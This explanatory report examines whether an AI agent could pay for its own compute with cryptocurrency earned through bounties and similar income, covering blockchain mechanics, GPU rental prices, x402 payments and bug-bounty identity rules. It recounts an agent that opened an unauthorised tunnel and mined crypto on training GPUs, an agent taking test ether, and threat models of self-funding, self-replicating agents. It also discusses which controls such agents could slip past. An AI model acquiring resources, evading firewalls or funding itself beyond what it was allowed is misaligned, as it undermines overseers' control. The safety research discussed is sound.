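# Earning and spending cryptocurrency without a bank: whether an AI agent could pay for itself through bounties, trading, arbitrage and tokens

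## What counts as income that never leaves the blockchain

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose balances are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in matching copies and update by common rules. Bitcoin is the oldest cryptocurrency. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, underlies many of the financial services built on blockchains. Holding either requires no bank or paperwork, which has attracted people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. Banks check their customers' identities, and an agent has no passport and no legal standing to sign an account agreement, but it can generate a blockchain address to which anyone can send cryptocurrency.

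An agent might therefore pay for itself by earning cryptocurrency, holding it, and spending it on the computing power it needs to keep running, without any of the money passing through a bank at the agent's end. Whether this could work depends more on prices and competition than on cryptography, but the mechanics come first here because several of them limit what an agent can earn or spend.

### Keys, fees and contracts

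An Ethereum user controls money with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key is a very large random number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Software derives a public key from it, and from the public key an address to which others can send funds. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key or the address. To move money, the holder of the private key signs a transaction, and the network's computers check the signature. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, "you never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys"; the coins are entries on the ledger. People use "wallet" loosely, for either the key or the software that holds it.

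Every transaction requires a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of "gas", and the fee is the gas used times a price per unit. Most of that price is a base fee, which the network destroys, and the rest is a tip to the validator who proposes the block. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units and a typical token swap about 184,500. At an illustrative price of 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), the transfer costs 0.00021 ether and the swap about 0.0018. Prices rise when the network is busy, which is partly why cheaper networks have been built on top of Ethereum. Ethereum accepts fees only in ether, so an owner who holds only other tokens ordinarily cannot move them without first getting some ether or having someone else cover the fee.

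A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain, with its own address and balance. Its code, rather than a private key, controls its funds, and the code runs only when a transaction reaches it. Apart from ether, most tokens on Ethereum are smart contracts that keep a list of who holds how much. Stablecoins are tokens that aim to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The companies behind the largest stablecoins keep dollar assets in reserve and redeem the tokens for dollars. An agent with bills priced in dollars can hold stablecoins to avoid price swings that could halve its savings in a month.

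A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts through which anyone with a wallet can swap one token for another. Many such exchanges have no order book and no human dealer. They hold pools of two tokens and set the price by the constant-product rule:

x × y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and a swap must leave their product k unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar stablecoins, so that k is 20,000,000 and the quoted price is $2,000 per ether. A trader pays in 2,000 stablecoins. The pool now has 202,000 of them, and to preserve k it must keep 20,000,000 ÷ 202,000 = 99.01 ether, which leaves 0.99 for the trader. The trader has paid about $2,020 per ether, 1% worse than the quote, and the next buyer faces a price of about $2,040. (Real pools also charge a fee, which goes mainly to whoever supplied the tokens.)

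Under this rule, the larger the sale, the lower the average price. Someone selling 100 ether into the same pool would receive $100,000, although the ether is worth $200,000 at the quoted price. Multiplying a holding by the last price therefore overstates what it would sell for, and the overstatement can be enormous for a new token with a shallow pool.

Flash loans have no close counterpart in ordinary banking. A contract lends a sum on condition that the borrower repays it, with any fee, before the same transaction ends. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network discards every step of the transaction. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and has no reason to ask for collateral or a name. An agent with no money of its own could in principle trade with millions this way, but the trade must open and close within one transaction, so the agent couldn't use the loan to pay for a server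 or hold a position overnight.

An off-ramp is a service that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Most off-ramps are companies with bank accounts, and many countries legally require them to check a customer's identity (often called KYC, for "know your customer") before paying out. An agent without identity documents would most obviously get stuck at this step, which is why income that never needs an off-ramp is interesting.

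### A definition and four awkward cases

Crypto-native income is money that an earner receives, holds and spends as cryptocurrency, without converting it to ordinary currency. This applies regardless of who the earner is or what others do with the coins afterwards.

Income can be paid entirely in cryptocurrency and still be impossible for an agent to collect. Suppose a project pays a bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw under its rules, in stablecoins, but only after the finder passes an identity check. The payment is crypto-native because no dollars change hands, but an agent without a legal identity cannot collect it. Wallets can involve a similar check. The Paypers' *OwlTing launches AI agent wallet for stablecoin payments* describes a wallet for agents that generates and stores its keys on the user's own device, but whose sign-up includes identity verification. That check is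 part of the company's service and not of the keys, which carry no identity.

Income that stays on the blockchain may not belong to the agent if a human holds the wallet's key. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, announced "Agentic Wallets" in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, they let agents spend, earn and trade within limits that the user sets on each session and transaction. An agent using a wallet that a human controls is like an employee with a company card. It makes sense to count whoever can move the funds as the earner. If the agent and its operator both have the key, the income is the agent's only until the operator decides to move it.

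In a third case, an agent pays 500 stablecoins for computing time, and the seller converts them to dollars that afternoon to cover an electricity bill. The agent's income still counts, because neither the agent nor its operator converted it. If the operator had sold the coins and paid a cloud bill by card, the income would not qualify. A stricter definition that also ruled out conversion by the seller would exclude nearly all income, because power companies and chip makers mostly want ordinary money. But even under the looser definition, the agent still relies on a business somewhere in the supply chain that has a bank account and probably has rules about its customers.

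The last case is cryptocurrency mined on someone else's machines. Mining means contributing computation to run the ledger of Bitcoin or certain other networks in return for new coins. *Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025), a technical report on an open-source agent model named ROME from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes such an incident in about a page. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic patterns typical of mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the strange traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools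 and executing code. The logs showed that the agent had started those calls. In one episode, it opened a connection to an outside machine of a type that allows access back in past a firewall. The team also saw graphics processors meant for training diverted to mining. No prompt had asked for the connection or the mining, and neither served the assigned task.

Wang and colleagues state that the diversion happened, but some press coverage described only an attempt. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) did so, as did the text of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), though not its headline.

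Matching traffic to tool calls is decent evidence that the agent's own actions produced the connections. But the account doesn't give the coin, wallet, amount or duration, and it includes none of the logs, so nobody outside the team can tell whether any coins reached an address that the agent controlled. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the passage appears in a discussion of how the team assembled training data but attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The phrase "instrumental side effects" suggests that the agent wanted money as a means to something, but the passage gives no evidence of any purpose. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment and got no immediate reply.

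Even if some did, they would have the right form but be a poor example of income, because Alibaba paid for the processors and the electricity. At market prices for those inputs, the agent may well have run at a loss: if mining on rented graphics processors reliably earned more than the rent, people would rent them and mine until it no longer did. An agent that has taken over someone else's processors also already has what it would be earning money to buy. What an agent takes should be counted separately from what it earns, whether it takes computing power or uses a flaw in a smart contract to take funds (an exploit). The test Ethereum tokens that an OpenAI research model took to finish a coding task also count as taken (Dent, 2026, *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*).

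### The argument in four premises

With the definition in place, the case for a self-supporting agent runs as follows.

1. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a legal identity.
2. It can earn more cryptocurrency than it spends on earning it.
3. It can keep the money.
4. It can buy computing power with it.

So it can sustain itself.

The argument is slightly too loose, because a surplus of one dollar a month would satisfy premise 2. The surplus has to cover whatever the agent needs to keep running. An illustrative target of $2,000 a month, net of the cost of earning it, makes it easier to compare sources of income. That cost has to include the model calls the agent uses to think, since a trading strategy can look profitable on the ledger and still lose money once those calls are counted.

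The premises must also hold for the same money at the same time. An agent that relies on anonymity can't collect a bounty that is paid only to a named person. The issuer may be able to freeze the stablecoin that sellers accept most readily. The premises must keep holding month after month, because one lucky trade pays for only a few months of computing.

### Why some researchers see a danger here

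*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) is a position paper from the University of Cambridge and Cornell Tech. It argues that agents with access to money on a blockchain could do harm in ways that agents with access to bank money could not. The argument starts from the properties of blockchains.

Sovereignty is the first of these. Ordinary money generally moves through banks and similar institutions, so a bank, or a government pressuring one, can watch a payment, stop it, or freeze the account. No one has that power over a blockchain unless they control a majority of its nodes, which is hard to do. Immutability means that transfers are final, even those sent to the wrong person, which a bank could often reverse if they were ordinary payments. It also means that a fraudulent contract can keep collecting from victims after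 the agent that wrote it has stopped running. Pseudonymity means that the ledger shows addresses instead of names, so an observer may be unable to connect an address to an agent, or even to tell that an agent rather than a person is using it.

Marino and Juels add that smart contracts pay automatically when their conditions are met, so a supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer or know what the buyer is. Sellers of computing power are among the suppliers they say might unknowingly serve a harmful agent. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, and the agent, if it is still running, may keep collecting the proceeds.

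Money helps with almost any goal, and cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services. They therefore argue that evaluators should treat mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, a step toward an agent that copies itself and pays for its own computers. They suggest that it may be nearly impossible to stop an agent from raising money for computing power through ordinary trading.

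Marino and Juels concede substantial limits. Exchanges, other ramps and companies that hold users' private keys in custodial wallets can identify customers and turn them away. Stablecoin issuers can write controls into their contracts that block an address or freeze and confiscate its tokens. Investigators can sometimes use the public ledger to work out who is behind an address, and Ethereum has undone transactions at least once. Marino and Juels accept that the harms are milder where these limits exist, and they base several of their proposed defences on them. They also doubt that the controls are tight, noting that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezing powers.

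Marino and Juels define ramps broadly, as places where coins change into ordinary money, other coins, or goods and services, so buying computing power with coins counts as using a ramp. An agent that never uses ordinary money avoids the exchange's identity check, but it still has to deal with a seller, who can ask questions too.

The paper answers the possible objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit by arguing that agents can work at a scale people cannot, make mistakes, and may pursue money as an intermediate goal nobody gave them. That reply seems fair but limited. The larger gap for this report is that the paper examines how hard it would be to stop an agent that has money, while mostly taking the money for granted and measuring no returns. One of its three opening incidents is the Alibaba case. In the other two, agents lost funds. Lobstar Wilde meant to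 tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and AIxbt sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had injected a command. The immutability that protects an agent's earnings from a court order also protects a thief who empties its wallet.

### Holding coins without a name

Premise 1 is true and largely undisputed. *Ethereum accounts* lists four fields in an account: a transaction counter, a balance, and two hashes that refer to the account's code and storage. None of them holds a name. An account controlled by a private key is free to create, and whoever has the key can sign for the funds. A program that can generate a random number and do some arithmetic on it can therefore open an account without anyone's permission. Marino and Juels note that tests of whether a model could copy itself have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and they give an example from 2023.

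The premise holds in full for ether or bitcoin under a key that the agent generated, but it fails for a balance at an exchange that checks identities. A stablecoin falls in between, because an agent can receive and hold it without giving a name as long as the issuer doesn't freeze the address. Holding any of these assets is not the same as legally owning them, and the network neither grants nor checks legal ownership. The agent may not have exclusive control either, since its private key is a string of characters stored on some machine, and whoever runs that machine may be able to read it.

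That leaves premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 2 depends on premise 4, because how much an agent would have to earn depends on the price of computing power and how willing sellers are to accept coins for it.

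## What compute costs and whether cryptocurrency can buy it

For most agents, the largest running cost is the large language model. These models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most users rent GPUs by the hour. People usually quote prices for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU on sale since 2022. Nvidia's newer H200, B200 and B300 have more memory and cost more to rent.

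### The price of a GPU-hour

In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI hardware. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two figures directly because they rest on different data and dates. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so an agent renting a single chip would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

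The target income of $2,000 a month is based on renting one H100 around the clock at the lower price of $2.74 an hour, for an average month of 730 hours. An agent that just meets the target would have nothing left over after paying for the H100. At $3.53 an hour, the same income would run out on the 24th day.

Many offers cost more. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts the on-demand range at about $2 to $12 an hour, with most single chips between $2 and $7. Interruptible capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, sometimes costs less than $2. Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells prepaid blocks of time on a machine with eight H100s for $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per chip, according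 to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power, reports a median price of $3.38 for August across 69 providers.

| Offer | Price per H100-hour | Hours that $2,000 buys | Eight H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash's own price (Narahari) | $2.73 | 733 | $15,900 |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | 730 | $16,000 |
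| Median posted price, August (Akash Network) | $3.38 | 592 | $19,700 |
| Median advertised price, October (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | 567 | $20,600 |
| Nebius, from 1 October (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | 444 | $26,300 |
| AWS prepaid blocks, October (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | 335 | $34,900 |

The AWS row makes the offer look better for a small buyer than it is, because the block is a whole eight-chip machine and $2,000 buys only about 42 hours of it. At the top of Narahari's range, $12.29 per chip-hour, an eight-GPU machine costs nearly $72,000 a month.

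Long commitments lower the price. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that quotes for a whole H100 server in China averaged about 82,500 yuan a month in October. That is roughly $11,800 at seven yuan to the dollar, well below the $16,000 in the table. But a lease of one or five years is a contract between legal persons, and the lessor wants some assurance that the tenant will keep paying. An agent that pays as it goes will mostly face on-demand prices.

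Those prices are unstable. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites data from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, showing that an H100 rented for $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, also citing Ornn, reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. A chip that rents for $2,000 a month after a 35% rise cost about $1,480 before it. An agent with a fixed income and no savings would not have been able to keep paying for many months while rents rose like this.

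Newer chips are even harder to afford. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, or about $6,950 a month. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites an Ornn price of $6.53 for the H200, up from $4.56 in early September.

There were some signs by then that prices were easing. The article mainly reports that SpaceX, which also rents out GPUs, had cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for B300-class chips fell 10% in November. Musk says in the same article that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for larger,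 well-connected ones. If he is right, an agent would be better off renting at the small end of the market, though he has chips to rent out and this is only his impression.

### Renting a machine or renting a model

An agent can run a model itself if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights have to fit in the GPU's memory, and a rough rule gives the space they need:

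memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 60 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text it is processing. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it requires an eight-GPU machine. The target income therefore pays for a mid-sized open model, but running one of the largest models costs at least eight times as much.

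The other option is to pay a company for access to a model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which one program sends requests to another. The company runs the hardware, shares it among many customers and charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Take illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If each step of an agent's work involves reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500, a step costs

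20,000 × $0.000003 + 500 × $0.000015 = $0.0675

and $2,000 buys about 29,600 steps, or one every minute and a half, day and night. Some companies charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which helps an agent that keeps resending the same history.

An agent of this kind still needs a server to run its own program, but an ordinary one without a GPU is enough. At the rates that Asianet Newsable lists for Nebius from October ($0.015 an hour per virtual processor and $0.0045 per gibibyte of memory), a small machine with two processors and eight gibibytes costs $48 a month. If the agent takes one step every ten minutes, its total bill is about $340 a month. The $2,000 target is an estimate of what it costs to keep a whole GPU busy, and an agent that buys tokens and uses them sparingly could run for much less.

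The drawback is that the agent depends on a company that can monitor its use and close its account. The agent would still have its program and its money, but it would have no model to run on until it found another supplier. It could hold accounts with several companies or fall back on an open-weight model. The open-weight model is likely to be worse, though, since developers have usually kept their strongest models behind an API. A worse model would affect the agent's income as well as its costs, so an agent that only just covers its costs with a leading model may not manage it with a weaker one.

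Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so an agent that runs one depends only on its host. The host can switch off the machine but cannot withdraw the model, and an agent with a backup and some money elsewhere could start again. The $2,000 therefore seems to buy independence from a model supplier, which could cut off an agent paying the $340 at will.

### Decentralised compute markets

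The most direct way to turn coins into computing time is to rent it on a market that runs on a blockchain. On Akash, one such market, a customer posts a description of the machine they want, providers bid to supply it, and the network's software holds the customer's deposit and pays the provider as the lease runs. Akash has taken payment in its own token, AKT, and in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

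The hardware is the same as elsewhere, and the price is nearly the same. Narahari, writing on Akash's own website, advertises an H100 at $2.73 an hour, one cent below the October index of completed rentals. A vendor's advertisement is weak evidence of what a tenant would get, and this one doesn't state how many such machines were free or for how long. Still, it suggests that paying in cryptocurrency brings neither a large premium nor a large discount. A provider that could get $2.74 from a neocloud customer has no reason to accept much less from someone paying in cryptocurrency.

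The availability of GPUs to rent has varied. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026, and existing customers were refusing to give theirs up. When supply is that short, a provider can rent out its machines without accepting an unfamiliar currency or type of customer.

On a market of this kind, the software identifies a tenant by a blockchain address, and payment doesn't require a name. But each machine on Akash has an owner, who can set terms of use and end a lease.

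Marino and Juels describe how ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, works with a blockchain network called Oasis so that developers can run agents inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. This makes it harder for the host to inspect an agent or copy its private key, but the host can still turn the machine off.

### Hosts and resellers that take coins

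Some conventional hosting companies accept cryptocurrency through a payment processor. The host issues an invoice in dollars, the processor quotes the equivalent in bitcoin or a stablecoin, and the customer has a short time to send it. The processor then typically pays the host in ordinary money, so the agent can spend its cryptocurrency without converting it first.

A customer who pays this way has the same kind of account as any other, with an email address and terms of service, and pays the ordinary price plus whatever the processor charges. The host may ask for identification when someone opens the account, or later if the use looks odd. The processor, a financial business with its own legal duties, may ask too. An agent that has paid for a month in advance could lose the balance if it can't provide identification.

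Resellers of model access sell credit that customers can spend on many models. If a reseller takes cryptocurrency, customers can use it to pay for a model whose developer accepts only cards. OpenRouter is the best-known reseller. Its traffic rose sharply from the spring of 2026, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported by Asianet Newsable. The figures cover all customers, however they paid, so they show that demand for resold models is large but not how much of it customers pay for in cryptocurrency.

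Using a reseller removes one obstacle, but the agent then depends on the goodwill of both the reseller and the model's developer. The developer can still set conditions on how people use its model and can cut off a reseller that ignores them.

### Paying by the request

Opening an account is awkward for a program, and a newer group of protocols tries to do without it. The largest is x402, which the exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare started in May 2025. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, now oversees it. x402 is named after one of the three-digit status codes that web servers send in response to requests, such as the familiar "404 Not Found". In 1997 engineers reserved 402 for "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, card fees made tiny payments uneconomic and the code went unused.

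To buy something over x402, such as a model's answer to a question, the agent first requests it from a server. The server responds with code 402 and machine-readable details of the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the signature. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, and the server returns the answer. The token is normally a stablecoin, and the company that submits the payment can cover the network fee, so the agent needn't hold ether as well.

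The x402 protocol requires a signature but not a name, though sellers can ask for more information and companies that settle payments can screen addresses first. Since x402 is only a way of paying, it doesn't set the price of computing. Any saving comes from being able to buy an hour of a service instead of a month.

Its usage is hard to measure. Visa, which commissioned its figures from the blockchain data company Artemis, counts $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions between the launch and 21 April 2026, or about 14 cents a payment, after removing identified test and sham activity. On the same page, Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which contradicts those totals. It may mean the typical payment, with a few large ones raising the mean. A rival, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first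 few weeks from mid-March 2026.

Estimates of x402's volume differ because some of the activity is wash trading, in which one party pays itself, or the seller sends the money back, to make a service look busy. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* gives three figures for 30-day volume: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and under $2 million from Artemis. Artemis classed about 48% of transactions, and about 81% of the money, as artificial. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the artificial share of transactions averaged 64% over the 91 days to 7 February 2026 and passed 90% on one day. By contrast, Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?*, written roughly 250 days after the protocol appeared, reports that the share fell from around 90% in the early days to the 20% range, with fewer transactions overall.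 Artemis reasonably keeps the details of its method secret so that projects can't game it, but this means outsiders can't check the classification.

By June 2026 the network had recorded more than 200 million transactions. According to Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code*, Artemis found that over 95% of the activity was signalling between programs rather than trade between buyers and sellers. Forkast puts genuine volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day and the average payment at $0.32. These sources clearly define a real transaction differently, but their estimates of genuine trade are all roughly $1 million to $3 million a month.

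That is very little compared with the target income. An agent spending $2,000 a month spends about $66 a day, so the genuine x402 volume that Forkast reports would support roughly 430 to 610 such agents if all of it went on computing, but people also use x402 to buy data and other services. However, some customers have moved beyond experimenting with pennies. Payments above $1 grew from about half of the value moving through x402 in its early days to about 95% by early 2026, according to Chainalysis data in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

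For a single agent, the small volume matters less than the range of things on sale. The agent needs only one seller who offers a decent model or a rentable GPU at a fair price and stays in business. Premise 4, that an agent can buy computing power with its coins, looks true at the scale of one GPU. It is much less certain that the agent could keep buying if somebody wanted to stop it.

### Who can refuse the sale

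A host or model company can choose whom to serve, and its terms usually allow it to suspend an account over abuse, false details or a legal request. It also has commercial reasons to care who the customer is. Visa asks whether the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious instruction redirects its spending. The law hasn't settled this even for cases where a person did delegate the task. If nobody owns the agent, the only parties left who might be held responsible are those that sold it something, and they may prefer not to take that risk.

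The issuer of a stablecoin can stop a payment without the seller's involvement. A typical dollar stablecoin is a smart contract that rejects transfers from any address the issuer has put on a blocklist. The tokens stay at the blocked address, and the holder still has the private key but can't use it to move them. Some contracts also let the issuer destroy the blocked tokens. In August 2022, after the United States sanctioned the service Tornado Cash, Circle blocked its stablecoin, USDC, at the sanctioned addresses.

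An issuer's power to block addresses matters to an agent that buys computing, because x402 sellers mostly want stablecoins and hosts set their prices in dollars. An agent that saved in ether would be out of an issuer's reach until it paid a bill, but it wouldn't know what its savings would be worth by then. An issuer also has to know which address to block. A thief's address attracts attention because the victim complains, but an agent that earns honestly and rents one GPU gives nobody a reason to look.

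Marino and Juels suggest several measures that would change this. Wallet companies and exchanges could monitor the accounts of known agents, and researchers could look for ways to tell an agent's transactions from a person's. Stablecoin companies could require evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, before allowing an unusual payment. That requirement would seriously hinder an unsupervised agent, although Marino and Juels expect that agents might trick people into approving payments without much thought. All of these measures are proposals for research, and each would also inconvenience people who chose blockchains to avoid such checks.

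Governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as they require of banks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The rule had not been finalized a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The other order, from 2021, concerned foreign hackers' use of American servers. Such a rule would fit an ownerless agent badly because it sorts customers into domestic and foreign, and a program without a nationality is neither.

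Financial regulation requires identity checks mainly from exchanges and custodial wallets. A company that sells computing time for stablecoins is a merchant, so those requirements generally don't apply to it. It may well check its customers anyway, to avoid fraud or comply with sanctions, but that depends on the company and the country.

### Testing whether agents can buy compute

Evaluators have studied buying compute mainly as one step in a sequence in which a model obtains a copy of its own weights, rents a machine, installs itself and keeps running without its developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure these skills. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that guard financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded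 less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

The strongest models did best on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst on installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. An agent that only has to pay its own bills needs the early stages, so weakness in the later ones is less of an obstacle to it. However, the original RepliBench paper, from April 2025, reported that its agents could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks.

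The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A real attempt has to get through several steps in a row undetected. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retrying would improve those odds where failure has no consequences, but a failed identity check may lead to a closed account. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also reports the institute's caveat that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. All these results come from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved considerably since, so the success rates are better treated as a minimum than as a current estimate.

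METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It describes a population of AI agents outside anyone's control that make money, spend it on GPUs and use them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. These agents earn their income largely from crime such as online fraud, rather than from bounties or trading, but they face the same problem of buying compute.

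Growth requires much more income than survival. If a copy costs $2,000 a month to run, one that earns $2,000 can only cover its own costs. For the population to double every month, each copy must earn $4,000 while competing with the others for the same opportunities. Several agents can share a GPU, which lowers the cost per agent, but each must still earn twice its cost to sustain that growth. Critics of the threat model mostly focus on the purchase of compute. They argue that online crime is hard to stop, but that providers can refuse to sell and that agents become easier to find as they rent more hardware.

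The prices above support the critics when the population of agents is large. Ten thousand agents with a GPU each would spend about $20 million a month, many times the highest estimate of genuine trade over x402. They would have to rent from large companies, in quantities that a sales department would notice. A single agent renting one H100 would be one small customer among many, and would find it harder to get the $2,000 a month than to avoid notice.

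## Bug bounties: being paid to report flaws in smart contracts

An agent might earn its $2,000 a month by reporting flaws in other people's smart contracts. A flaw can cost users millions of dollars in minutes, so many projects pay outsiders who report one before a thief uses it. The work seems to suit an agent because the code is often public, the whole job happens on a computer, and the reward usually arrives in cryptocurrency.

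A bug bounty is a project's standing offer to pay the first person who reports a qualifying flaw. The project publishes what it wants checked and how much it will pay. Many projects run their bounties through a platform that hosts the rules and screens the reports. Immunefi, one of the largest platforms, says more than 330 projects use it.

An audit contest has a deadline and a fixed pool of prize money. Independent researchers search the same code for flaws, and judges divide the pool among the valid findings, giving more to the serious ones. The best-known contest platform was Code4rena, which the security firm Zellic bought in August 2024, according to The Block's *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena* (2024). Zellic describes a standard contract under which 96% of the pool went back to the project if nobody found a flaw of medium or high severity.

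Contestants who find the same flaw share the money for it. Suppose a pool of $50,000 covers ten flaws of equal weight. Someone who finds a flaw alone gets $5,000, but if five people find it, each gets $1,000. With a $5,000 bounty, whoever reported the flaw first would get everything. If all five are equally likely to be first, each would average $1,000 under either system. The contest pays more steadily, which matters to an agent with monthly bills.

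### One report, from submission to payment

Immunefi runs a bounty on its own vaults, which are smart contracts where clients can set aside money for future rewards. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the vaults that would let a thief take $300,000.

The flaw first has to be in scope. Immunefi accepts reports of flaws in any asset it owns, even one it hasn't listed, if the damage is of a type it has agreed to pay for. It doesn't pay for problems already described in its published audits, even if it never fixed them.

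The reward depends on severity. For a critical smart contract flaw, Immunefi pays 10% of the funds directly at risk, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000, so a flaw that puts $300,000 at risk would earn $30,000. If the attack also needs another protocol, such as a lender that provides a flash loan, Immunefi lowers the severity by one level.

The agent has to attach a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. The code must run on a private copy of the blockchain, because Immunefi permanently bans anyone who tests on the live network. Staff then check whether they already knew about the problem. Immunefi promises to publish known issues or log them privately in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss a new report by claiming the flaw was already known.

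If the two sides disagree, Immunefi's staff mediate for up to 60 days. After that the dispute can go to arbitration in London, and any money in the project's vault stays locked until it ends. These protections are worth less to an agent than to a person, because software without legal standing probably couldn't bring a claim, and the agent would spend $4,000 on computing during two months of mediation at the target rate.

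Immunefi checks a researcher's identity after confirming that the flaw is real. It may ask any researcher for a country of residence, which a program can't answer well. For critical flaws, it also requires government identification, which an outside company verifies. Immunefi pays in USDC only after these checks, so an agent without documents would not get the $30,000.

Some programmes also reward people who rescue funds while an attack is under way. The rescuer has six hours to send everything to the project's vault and can't deduct even the transaction fees. Immunefi warns that such a rescue may be illegal in some countries and that it can't promise immunity from prosecution.

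### Rules on identity and on AI-written reports

Immunefi lets each client decide whether to check identities, so a project could pay an address and ask for nothing more. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum network, offers up to $2,000 for a flaw of low severity, $10,000 for medium, $50,000 for high and $1 million for critical, and pays in ether or the stablecoin DAI. It accepts anonymous reports but pays only people who send its lawyers their real name and proof of identity. An anonymous finder can have the reward donated to charity, so an agent could decide where the money goes but couldn't use it to cover its own costs.

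The Ethereum Foundation doesn't object to AI help, and it publishes guidance for AI agents that assist with reports, explaining what proof it expects. For a flaw in the network's software, the reporter must usually start a small private network and show the failure from beginning to end, or supply a reproducible test of how the software changes the ledger. A test of one isolated piece of code isn't enough. The reporter must also destroy a small amount of ether to submit anything, and there are no refunds. An agent with a funded wallet can meet all of these conditions and is excluded only because the foundation requires a name.

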